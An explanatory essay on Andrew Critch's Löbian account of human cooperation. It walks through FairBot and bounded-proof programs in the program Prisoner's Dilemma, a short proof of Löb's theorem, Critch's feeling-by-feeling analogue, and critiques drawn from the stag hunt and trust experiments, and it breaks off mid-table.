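# Critch's Löbian account of how people come to cooperate

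## How can programs cooperate because they can prove they will?

The mathematician Andrew Critch argues in "Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation: an example", a post on the web forum LessWrong, that people sometimes come to cooperate through a chain of feelings that resembles a proof of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. In his account, the members of a group cooperate because each came to trust that the group would, so their trust is self-fulfilling.

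The comparison comes from open-source game theory, a small field that studies games between computer programs that can read each other's source code. Some of these programs search for mathematical proofs about their opponents before they act. Two of them can end up cooperating solely because there is a proof that they will, and Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

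The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The table below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player: C | Column player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they would have had 2 each by cooperating. In the one-shot version, neither player can punish a defector in a later round.

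This argument assumes that neither player's choice can depend on the other's. Suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it outputs C or D. Switching to a program that defects may now change what the opponent does. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, because CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 1.

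CliqueBot is fragile, though. If someone adds a comment to one copy or translates it into another programming language, the two programs defect against each other even though they work the same way. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but people would have to do all the reasoning beforehand, and the list would leave out every program nobody thought of. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever finishes.

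FairBot, which goes back to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode both programs and proofs, so a claim about what a program outputs can be written as a claim about numbers.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though most people who consider the question expect them to defect. Each one cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. This looks like an infinite regress, which no finite proof could contain, so it seems that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting a version of the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several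 talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% of them expected defection.

### Löb's theorem and the FairBot argument

The explanation needs two symbols. The first, ⊢ A, means that the formal system (here Peano arithmetic) proves A. This is a statement about the system, made from outside it. The second, □A, is an arithmetical sentence inside the system which states that some number encodes a proof of A, so it can appear in the system's own proofs.

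Now take the sentence □A → A, "if A is provable, then A". It looks harmless, since anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes it for every A. But the system itself can prove it only in special cases, and Löb's theorem says which ones:

If ⊢ (□A → A), then ⊢ A.

In words, the system proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A. When A is a contradiction, □A → A amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Critch and colleagues give Löb's theorem a friendlier reading, in which a statement that would be self-fulfilling does fulfill itself. They recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan uses Löb's theorem to argue that the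 cure is bound to work.

For the two FairBots, let A be the sentence "both programs cooperate". The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a proof of A exists. With a line or two more it becomes a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and likewise a proof that the second one does.
2. The first FairBot is searching for a proof that the second cooperates. Under the supposition there is one, so the search finds it and the first FairBot cooperates. The second does the same.
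3. So if A is provable, A is true. Steps 1 and 2 used only the code of the two programs and elementary facts about proofs, and Peano arithmetic can check all of that. Hence ⊢ (□A → A).
4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A.
5. A proof of A therefore exists, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The regress disappears at step 3. Reaching that step requires knowing only what the programs would do if they found a proof of cooperation, not having such a proof. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof, using a sentence that refers to itself in place of the endless nested simulations.

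The same reasoning does not establish mutual defection, even though that outcome seemed just as consistent at the outset. Barasz and colleagues explain that FairBot's rule makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of cooperation but does not tell it to do anything if it finds a proof of defection. The rule therefore doesn't provide the implication that Löb's theorem would need to prove defection.

The argument also doesn't depend on the two programs being the same. They could be written by different programmers in different languages. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that FairBot cooperates even with a program that contains no proof search. That program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. A proof that this program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the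 program would then copy FairBot, so Löb's theorem applies here too.

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot meets this standard if Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the system proved a false statement that some defecting program cooperates, FairBot could cooperate with that program. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and FairBot would cooperate with every opponent. Hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is sound, but the assumption comes from outside the system. Two FairBots can cooperate with each other without it, because the proof only has to exist, but FairBot needs it to be safe against other opponents.

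FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns it 2 points when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that defects in this case and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

### Searches that have to stop

Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, as Oesterheld notes, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof of it exists. A version that can run has to stop searching at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a fixed length of k characters. If it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

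The limit matters even in easy cases. In the blog post *osgt is weird*, Critch points out that with k = 5 the program defects against an opponent that always cooperates, because no proof fits into five characters. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough for a proof about such a simple opponent.

The limit makes the case of two DupocBots look even more hopeless. Critch and colleagues describe how people try to work out what happens. Some try to reduce the problem to smaller values of k, as in a repeated game, but the game is played only once and DupocBot's decision does not depend on any program with a smaller limit. Others suppose that both answers are possible, but a deterministic program that always halts can return only one of them. Most picture proofs nested inside proofs until the k characters run out.

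A version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length restores cooperation. Critch proved it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 under a different title. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, which is roughly the space needed to write k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k beyond some point, that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Then the system also proves p[k] for all k beyond some point, possibly a later one.

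To apply this theorem, let p[k] be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with itself" and let f(k) be k. If a proof of p[k] fits into k characters, the search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, which is the theorem's hypothesis. So for all sufficiently large k, DupocBot cooperates with itself.

The search need not be slow. Checking all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but the theorem does not depend on the order. Critch and colleagues remark that if both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second.

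The published proof had a gap that was not found until July 2026. Levine was collecting open problems for mathematicians and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, audit them. The model found the gap and proposed a repair, and on July 28 Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine does not describe the gap, but one of the survey's open problems is to establish, for a specific proof system, the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. The phrase most likely means that the system itself must be able to prove that the length limit outgrows the extra length the argument adds, whereas the earlier version required only that the limit grow fast enough. Levine wants this result partly to find out how large "sufficiently large" is, since the theorem alone does not determine whether it means thousands of characters or astronomically more.

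### The mirror image

CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect against it, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It seems nicer than DupocBot, and in one respect it is, because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Most people would expect two CupodBots to cooperate with each other.

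For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other. Critch and colleagues prove this with the same theorem, taking p[k] to be "CupodBot with limit k defects against itself". If a short enough proof of that statement exists, the search finds it and CupodBot defects. A proof would therefore make the statement true, and by the theorem this means that a proof exists. CupodBot cooperates by default only when its search fails, and here the search succeeds.

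Löb's theorem can lead programs to defect as easily as to cooperate. The outcome depends on which choice the programs' rules make self-fulfilling, and two rules that look almost the same can lead to opposite outcomes. Critch and colleagues suspect that something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other well, and that would defect once they could predict defection.

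### What Lean has checked

The gap in the 2019 proof is less worrying now because DupocBot's cooperation no longer depends on that proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rebuilt the theory in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. Earlier work had not fully specified the proof system. They used Peano arithmetic with two extra constants for the actions C and D, and measured proof length in symbols. In this system they proved again that DupocBot cooperates with itself and that CupodBot defects against itself, in both cases for every sufficiently large k. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, but this does not affect the result because Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them.

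Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. Symmetry suggests that two mirror-image programs should play opposite actions, but C and D were not interchangeable inside the proof checker, so the programs were not perfect mirror images. Duclaux and colleagues got around this with an axiom that one of the two action constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging C and D throughout any proof then yields another valid proof of the same length.

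DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the letters C and D turns one of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which cannot happen because DupocBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action: DupocBot defects and gets 3 points, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. This holds for every k, however small.

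The Lean work also overturned Critch and colleagues' answer to an exercise they labeled easy. It concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They said DIMCID would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. But in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and DIMCID would then defect. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and by the bounded theorem it does defect once k is large.

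Some pairings remain undecided because one program has to prove that another program's search fails. A proof of a self-fulfilling statement fits within the limit, but a proof that a search fails may be longer than any proof the search examined. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finds none. DupocBot would have to prove that this search fails within its own limit of k characters. Whether such a proof fits is tied to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that the system has no short contradictions. If it fits, both programs cooperate. If not, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

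## How does Critch turn the proof into a sequence of feelings?

After Critch's 2019 paper extended Löb's theorem to searches that have to stop, a couple of dozen people asked him whether the theorem might describe how humans naturally cooperate. He answered "probably sometimes", and explained this answer in a post published on January 17, 2023. Two earlier posts prepared for it. "Löb's Lemma: an easier approach to Löb's Theorem" (December 24, 2022) shortens the proof, and "A Löbian argument pattern for implicit reasoning in natural language" (January 1, 2023) translates it into English. In the January 17 post, Critch looks for the same steps in a person's feelings.

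Critch describes two ways human cooperation could count as Löbian. In functionally Löbian cooperation, people notice that they expect cooperation from each other, and this leads them to cooperate, which makes the expectation correct. For example, you sense that someone will probably be nice to you in the future, so you decide to be nice to them now. Only the theorem's hypothesis and conclusion have to match what happens. The hypothesis corresponds to the fact that expecting cooperation would bring it about, and the conclusion corresponds to the cooperation that follows.

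Procedurally Löbian cooperation is a special case in which a person also gets from the hypothesis to the conclusion by roughly the same steps as the proof. Based on his own experience, Critch is confident that this sometimes happens, even to people who know no mathematics. Comparing the person's steps with the proof's requires the proof itself, which the FairBot argument took for granted.

### The proof in six lines

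Suppose the system proves □C → C for some sentence C. In the FairBot argument, C was "both programs cooperate". The aim is to get from there to a proof of C, using three rules about the box:

1. From ⊢ A, infer ⊢ □A. If a proof of A exists, the system can go through it line by line and confirm that it is a proof.
2. ⊢ □A → □□A. The system can also prove this about itself: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.
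3. ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, one more line produces a proof of B.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, a page from an online reference work, lists the same three rules as conditions on a formal definition of "provable", so the argument covers many systems besides Peano arithmetic. None of the rules allows the step from A to □A just because A is true. Rule 1 requires a proof of A, and rule 2 requires supposing that one exists.

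The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Call it Ψ (psi), and let it be equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then C". In symbols:

⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C)

Arithmetic has no word for "this", but the diagonal lemma, a standard result, guarantees that such a sentence exists. Roughly, the lemma shows how to construct a sentence about a number that is the sentence's own code.

Ψ closely resembles a paradox. Critch's example is "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning proves what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. A review essay in Inference (2021) compares self-reference to Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde, because logicians use it to prove some of their deepest theorems but it also generates contradictions.

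Arithmetic avoids the Santa Claus paradox because it can define provability for its own sentences but not truth. One reader of the Löb's Lemma post explained that provability is safer because supposing that Ψ is provable shows only that C is provable, not that C is true, as Ψ requires. The paradox would return if □C implied C for every sentence C. Löb's theorem assumes this implication for only one particular sentence C, and the result is a proof of C instead of a contradiction.

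Critch simplified the proof by separating out the part that does not need this assumption. He calls this part Löb's Lemma, and it states that □Ψ and □C are equivalent. The theorem uses only the forward direction, from □Ψ to □C. To prove this direction, suppose □Ψ.

- By rule 2, □□Ψ.
- The system proves that Ψ implies □Ψ → C, because that is how Ψ was built. By rule 1 this implication is provable, and by rule 3 a proof of Ψ then gives a proof of □Ψ → C. So □(□Ψ → C).
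- By rule 3, these two results together give □C.

Dropping the supposition leaves ⊢ □Ψ → □C.

For the other half of the lemma, if C is provable, then "if Ψ is provable, then C" is provable too, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second part is. That statement is equivalent to Ψ, so Ψ is provable. Critch's intuition for the lemma is that Ψ has very little content apart from C.

With the forward half in hand, the proof of Löb's theorem takes six lines:

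1. ⊢ □Ψ → □C, by Löb's Lemma.
2. ⊢ □C → C, by assumption.
3. ⊢ □Ψ → C, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ Ψ, because line 3 is equivalent to Ψ.
5. ⊢ □Ψ, from line 4 by rule 1.
6. ⊢ C, from lines 3 and 5.

The step from line 4 to line 5 relies on the self-reference. Line 4 completes a proof of Ψ, and Ψ implies C if such a proof exists.

The lemma also implies that Ψ is equivalent to the assumption in line 2. Since □Ψ and □C are equivalent, "if Ψ is provable, then C" is equivalent to "if C is provable, then C". So it is unsurprising that the system can prove Ψ once it has proved the assumption.

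### Was Critch allowed to suppose □Ψ?

The proof of the lemma supposes □Ψ, derives □C, and concludes that □Ψ implies □C. This last step relies on the deduction theorem, and a philosopher who read the post questioned whether Critch could use it. In standard modal logics (logics with a box that can stand for necessity, knowledge or provability), the theorem seems to let one suppose any P, apply rule 1 to get □P, and conclude P → □P. If the box means "necessarily", it would follow that whenever it is raining, it is necessarily raining.

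Critch answered that the deduction theorem does hold for Peano arithmetic, the system that ⊢ refers to here, but that rule 1 can't be applied to a line that depends on a supposition. His example was Peano arithmetic with the added assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This enlarged system proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent by repeating that assumption. But it does not prove that Peano arithmetic can prove this, because □ still refers to the original system. Critch added a warning about this to the post. His own proof is safe because it applies rule 1 only to the implication from Ψ to □Ψ → C, which the system proves without supposing anything.

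The logic literature supports him. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, found that the theorem is said to hold for modal logic in some standard works and to fail in others. They traced the disagreement to how each author applies rule 1. The deduction theorem fails in its usual form if the rule applies to assumptions, but holds if the rule applies only to lines that depend on no assumption. Hakli and Negri recommend the restriction and compare it to the familiar one in ordinary logic against inferring a claim about every x from an assumption about some x.

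A second reader showed that the lemma doesn't need the deduction theorem, since each step can be written as an implication from □Ψ. Critch agreed; he had used the theorem because he finds it intuitive to assume something, see what follows and then drop the assumption, and because it saves parentheses.

Another reader thought that splitting off the lemma hides what the proof computes. In this reader's view, proofs are programs, and the assumption □C → C is a function that takes an encoded proof of C and returns C. Löb's theorem then gives a fixed point of this function, much as a programmer can write a recursive function that doesn't refer to itself by name.

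### An invitation that has to be worked out

Critch had been trying for some time to make the theorem intuitive. In an earlier post, *Open technical problem*, he identified Ψ as the main obstacle for readers. People are used to documents that refer to themselves, as when an author writes "the aim of this post", but a single sentence that refers to itself seems strange. He asked for a proof that refers to itself as a whole, so that it would not need such a sentence.

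The party-invitation post keeps the strange sentence and puts it where self-reference is common. "You are hereby invited" means "you are invited by this utterance". In Critch's example, a guest who hopes for an ordinary invitation instead receives this message from the host:

> If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited.

"Implicit" here means that something follows logically from what the guest knows. Anything the guest knows explicitly is also implicit, since it follows from itself. Critch preferred the word to "deducible" partly because he planned to write later about implicit trust and implicit agreements. The box now means "it is implicit that", C is "you're invited", and the host's message is □C → C.

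The guest then considers the sentence Ψ, "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited", without assuming that it is true. If Ψ were implicit, the guest could work out that it was implicit and conclude from Ψ that there is an invitation, so the guest would be implicitly invited (line 1 of the proof). The host's message turns an implicit invitation into a real one (line 2). So if Ψ is implicit, the guest is invited (line 3). Ψ means the same thing, so Ψ is true (line 4). The guest worked this out using only things the guest knew, so Ψ is implicit (line 5) and the guest is invited (line 6).

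The host never invites the guest outright. The guest gets the invitation only by thinking about the message for long enough. Because he thought a reader might have misunderstood him, Critch later added that arguments in natural language are "basically never 'theorems'", since people are not perfectly rational and can accept every premise without being convinced of the conclusion.

### When a feeling "checks out"

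In the party example, the box still refers to logical deduction, although a person now carries it out. The January 17 post loosens the box's meaning further. Critch thinks that feelings carry out most unconscious processing, or at least that people experience this processing as feelings, so he looks for the steps of the proof in feelings.

To do this, Critch needs feelings that behave somewhat like sentences. He treats a feeling as having content, such as "pigs can probably fly", and calls it true or false depending on whether it correctly anticipates the world. If X is a feeling, □X is the further feeling that X "checks out". People may check their feelings in different ways. Critch assumes only that a person has some way to check a feeling, after which it may or may not seem verified.

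The same symbol has therefore had three meanings: provable in Peano arithmetic, implied by what a guest knows, and felt to be verified. Mathematicians have proved rules for the first meaning, but Critch doesn't formulate any for the third. Where the proof derives a line from earlier ones, a person in his example often simply senses it.

In Critch's example, he is spending time with a group and wondering whether they will end up doing something cooperative. The table shows his feelings beside the proof, with a lowercase c for the feeling that replaces the sentence C.

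| What the person feels | In symbols | Place in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe we will all do the cooperative thing. | c | The sentence to be proved |
| I have a tentative feeling about its own validity, and I am hearing it correctly. | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → c) | The construction of Ψ |
| There isn't much in that feeling besides the expectation that we will cooperate. | □Ψ → □c | Line 1 |
| If we come to expect cooperation, we will cooperate. | □c → c | Line 2 |
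| The tentative feeling now seems true. | □Ψ → c, which is Ψ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| It checks out, so we are going to cooperate. | □Ψ, and therefore c | Lines 5 and 6 |

The feeling c is that everyone in the group is going to cooperate, but at first Critch only wonders whether this is true. Then the group begins to seem "wholesome" to him, and the feeling Ψ appears. Ψ is roughly the feeling that if this very feeling is valid, everyone will cooperate. He describes Ψ as humble because it leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In feeling it, he considers that it might be valid but doesn't assert that it is.

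At this stage Critch believes that he has heard Ψ correctly, meaning that its content really is "if Ψ checks out, then c", but he doesn't yet believe Ψ itself. He calls this belief about the content B to keep it separate from belief in Ψ. Similarly, a person can be sure of the exact wording of a rumor without believing it. The same distinction appears in the proof, where the system proves the equivalence Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C) at the outset but doesn't prove Ψ until line 4. In arithmetic the diagonal lemma supplies Ψ on demand, but in the example Ψ arises as the person warms to the group.

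Critch next examines Ψ and finds little in it besides the anticipation of cooperation, so if Ψ checks out, c does too. This matches the forward half of Löb's Lemma, but the person only has to notice how little Ψ contains, and doesn't go through the lemma's proof with its nested boxes. Critch offered the same intuition for the lemma in arithmetic.

Next, Critch believes that if it checks out to him that the group will probably cooperate, he will feel good about the others, feel part of a team and want to do his part. He thinks the other members of this particular group work the same way. His own willingness would not be enough, because c is about everyone. Together, the two beliefs give □c → c, which means that if the group can get into a mood in which its members expect cooperation, they will cooperate.

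This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, and the only step that depends on what the group is like. The earlier steps concern only how Ψ is related to c, so a person could take them even among strangers who had no wish to help each other. There the steps would not lead to cooperation, because expecting such people to cooperate would not make them do it. Critch gets the assumption from an impression of people's characters, whereas two FairBots get the corresponding assumption from their source code.

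Once he holds this belief, Ψ begins to resonate and feel true. If Ψ checks out then c checks out, and if c checks out then the group cooperates. So if Ψ checks out the group cooperates, which is the content of Ψ. The equivalence between Ψ and line 2 suggests why Ψ starts to feel true at this point. If that equivalence carries over from sentences to feelings, Ψ is a less direct form of the belief that expecting cooperation would produce it. Someone who holds that belief about the group already has the reason to accept Ψ.

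Ψ still has to check out. In arithmetic this is automatic, because rule 1 turns any proof of Ψ into a proof that Ψ is provable. But a feeling can seem true to a person before they have checked it, so □Ψ requires a further step of checking. When Critch senses that Ψ has been verified, he combines this with "if Ψ checks out, then c" and concludes that the group will cooperate.

That conclusion is still an anticipation, and it becomes correct only if the members act on it. Critch warns that human intuition is neither perfectly logical nor perfectly self-referential, so a group can roughly satisfy the hypothesis of Löb's theorem and still fail to cooperate.

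## Which human cooperation fits the pattern, and does the argument hold?

Critch does not think most human cooperation follows the proof. He estimates that around 40% of his own quick, non-deliberate responses in groups are functionally Löbian, including around 10% that are also procedurally Löbian. He got these figures by introspection and doesn't know the average for other people, though he suspects it might be higher. He describes himself as somewhat disagreeable, and the procedural kind seems to him to draw on a willingness to go along with others.

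### Cooperation that doesn't depend on expecting it

Critch gives three examples that he does not count as Löbian. In the first, Alice sees that Bob is hungry and gives him food, expecting nothing in return. Bob later sees that she has dropped her wallet and returns it with nothing missing. Both are better off, but Alice acted out of sympathy, not because of anything she expected from Bob.

The second example is duty. Alice and Bob are farm inspectors, and Alice's job includes driving Bob to inspections each morning. She picks him up even when he is cranky, and she might still do so if she learned he was under investigation for embezzlement. She would presumably refuse if she expected him to do something terrible once he got into the car. That would be defection based on expected defection, but it still wouldn't match the theorem, in which two CupodBots prove that they will defect and then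 do. Bob never gets into the car, so Alice's expectation never comes true.

The third is tit-for-tat, a strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. This player responds to past cooperation and doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do next.

Critch also describes a case that he can't classify. He likes to be slightly nicer to Bob than Bob is to him. Bob seems to be about 5/10 nice, so Critch is 6/10 nice, then Bob goes to 7, and so on until both reach 10. Critch may have been anticipating that Bob would keep being nice, which would be Löbian, or repaying what Bob had already done, which would be tit-for-tat. He thinks both could be happening at once. Such cases are probably common, since people mostly judge what someone will do from what that person has done. The 40% figure therefore depends a good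 deal on how Critch sorts them.

### One person's feeling and everyone's conduct

In Critch's sequence of feelings, c is the feeling that everyone in the group will cooperate. But the feeling is in one person's mind, and it can move only that person to act. Suppose the group is just Alice and Bob. To get from "c checks out to Alice" to "Alice and Bob both cooperate", three things have to be true:

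1. If c checks out to Alice, Alice cooperates.
2. If c checks out to Bob, Bob cooperates.
3. If c checks out to Alice, it also checks out to Bob.

Critch covers the second condition by saying that the other people in the group "work the same way". He covers the third only loosely, when he imagines the group getting into a good mood together. Even if Alice and Bob react to trust in exactly the same way, Alice will end up cooperating alone if she has warmed to the group and Bob is still wary.

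Two FairBots don't have this problem because they share one box. Both search the same proofs in the same formal system, so a proof available to one is available to the other. People each have their own "checks out". A shared mood can make these judgments agree, and people can often see that others are enjoying themselves. They also tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. This could lead Alice to believe the third condition even if it is false.

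The step from Ψ to □Ψ is also less secure for feelings. A feeling may check out because the person is tired, flattered or eager to belong. FairBot's safety depends on the soundness of Peano arithmetic, and nobody has shown that feelings are comparably reliable. When c checks out wrongly, the person cooperates with people who defect, which is what confidence tricksters try to bring about.

Critch concedes that the theorem can fail for people, so none of this contradicts him. But FairBot is interesting because it both cooperates and can't be exploited, and his analogy carries over only the cooperation. A person who cooperates by Critch's route has no such protection against exploitation.

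### How much can people see?

People can't read each other the way these programs can. As Levine notes, they have to rely on signs such as voice, posture and face, and they use contracts, treaties or audits when they need others to believe a promise.

Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial transparency by giving each program a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. Their adaptation of DupocBot looks for a proof that each program on the list will cooperate, adds up the probabilities of those for which it finds one, and cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs it found a proof for.

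They also proved a theorem about when partial transparency makes no difference. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program they submit and whatever they learn about the opponent, they could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action they like. If both players have undetectable deviations and don't randomize, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, where neither player can read the other. An outcome is stable if neither player can gain by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection, because a program can reward or punish only what it can detect. A player who can defect while looking the same as before has no reason not to.

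For people, the corresponding case is a group in which anyone could seem just as warm while planning to leave the work to others. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, warmth would then be no evidence that someone will cooperate, and mutual cooperation would not be stable. A good record is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, someone who knows which occasions are tests can behave well on those and defect on the rest.

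Most people are not such good actors, and the theorem applies only if every deviation is hidden. If some intentions show, the theorem no longer rules out cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee it either. Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in simulated populations playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. So it matters for Critch's account how hard it is to fake being wholesome, and we can't learn that from the proof of Löb's theorem.

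### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't undermine cooperation that was already stable in the ordinary game. Critch's example may be of this kind, since he describes feeling part of a team once he expects the group to cooperate, which makes him *want* to do his part. Someone who wants to cooperate when others do is not facing the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

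In the version of the game used for the programs, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating. Suppose that doing one's part alongside others is worth an extra w points. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + w points, while a player facing a defector still gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If w is greater than 1, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt.

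Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, discuss a family of theories that work this way. Each player has a "primary" payoff, usually money, and an "all-in" payoff that also includes motives such as fairness or not wanting to let someone down. The all-in payoff determines what the player does, and in some of these theories it depends on beliefs, so a person may prefer to keep faith because they think someone expects it of them.

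This makes cooperation between Critch's friends much less surprising than cooperation between the programs. The people who submit two FairBots still have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, yet their programs cooperate. Critch's friends cooperate because, by the time they act, each prefers to. They still have to come to expect cooperation from one another, and Löb's theorem might help explain how they do.

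### Two hunters and two self-fulfilling expectations

Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare, without knowing what the other will do. Catching a stag takes two people. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other hunter: stag | Other hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If p is the probability that the other hunter hunts stag, then hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain. Stag is worth choosing only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other has a 50% chance of joining expects 2 from hunting stag and so hunts hare, even though both would do better hunting stag together.

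"If we both expect to hunt stag, we will hunt stag" is true of these two hunters, and it is the counterpart of □c → c, the assumption of Löb's theorem. But "if we both expect to hunt hare, we will hunt hare" is equally true. The hunters can know both facts, and know that they both know them, and still have no idea which animal they will hunt.

Let S be "both hunt stag" and H be "both hunt hare". If Peano arithmetic proved both □S → S and □H → H, then by Löb's theorem it would prove both S and H, which contradict each other. A consistent system can therefore prove at most one of the two conditionals, and if it proves one, it also proves that conditional's conclusion. For the programs, the code determines which one is proved. Two hunters can believe both conditionals without contradiction, so human expectation does not obey the rules that the proof relies on.

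Critch's sequence of feelings has the same difficulty. In a tense group, c could be the feeling that everyone will look after themselves. If people who expect this do look after themselves, each step goes through as before, and the feeling that nobody will cooperate eventually checks out. In Critch's example, the expectation of cooperation grew because the group had begun to seem wholesome before Ψ appeared. The steps that followed would have supported either expectation.

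Some groups do seem to settle into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports this pattern from public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages, in which people decided how much to contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone. We would expect this pattern if expectations of high and low cooperation are both self-fulfilling, but other differences between groups could also produce it.

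The idea that a belief can make itself true is much older than Critch's post. A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true if people believe it, but this leaves open whether they will believe it. Löb's theorem settles that question for proof systems, since proving that a belief would fulfill itself is enough to prove the belief. Functionally Löbian cooperation needs only the older idea. Löb's theorem could add an account of why people expect cooperation: they notice that expecting it would bring it about, and this helps them to expect it. The stag hunt shows that this is not a valid inference for people. They might still make it, especially in a friendly group where it doesn't occur to them that expecting others not to cooperate would also be self-fulfilling, but that is a claim about psychology.

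### Do expectations cause cooperation?

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments on the link between expecting cooperation and cooperating. These provide evidence about the functional claim but not the procedural one, because they record only what people expected and what they then did. Someone who went through Critch's whole sequence would produce the same data as someone who simply expected cooperation and joined in.

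Bacharach and colleagues asked whether people fulfill others' trust because they believe those others trust them. They recruited 80 people in Oxford and paired them for 160 plays of a trust game. The truster chose whether to trust, and at the same time the trustee chose whether to fulfill or violate that trust. Fulfilled trust earned each player £3, but if the trustee violated it, the trustee got £4.50 and the truster lost £3. The three versions of the game differed only in what happened if the truster withheld trust.

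Before choosing, each truster stated how likely their partner was to fulfill. Each trustee saw the average statement of the *other* trusters in the session and then guessed what their own partner had said. The last column below gives the estimated rise in the trustee's probability of fulfilling as this guess goes from 0 to 100%.

| Version | If trust is withheld (truster, trustee) | Trusters' average confidence | Trustees who fulfilled | Effect of feeling trusted |
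|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | £0, £3 | 28% | 27% | none |
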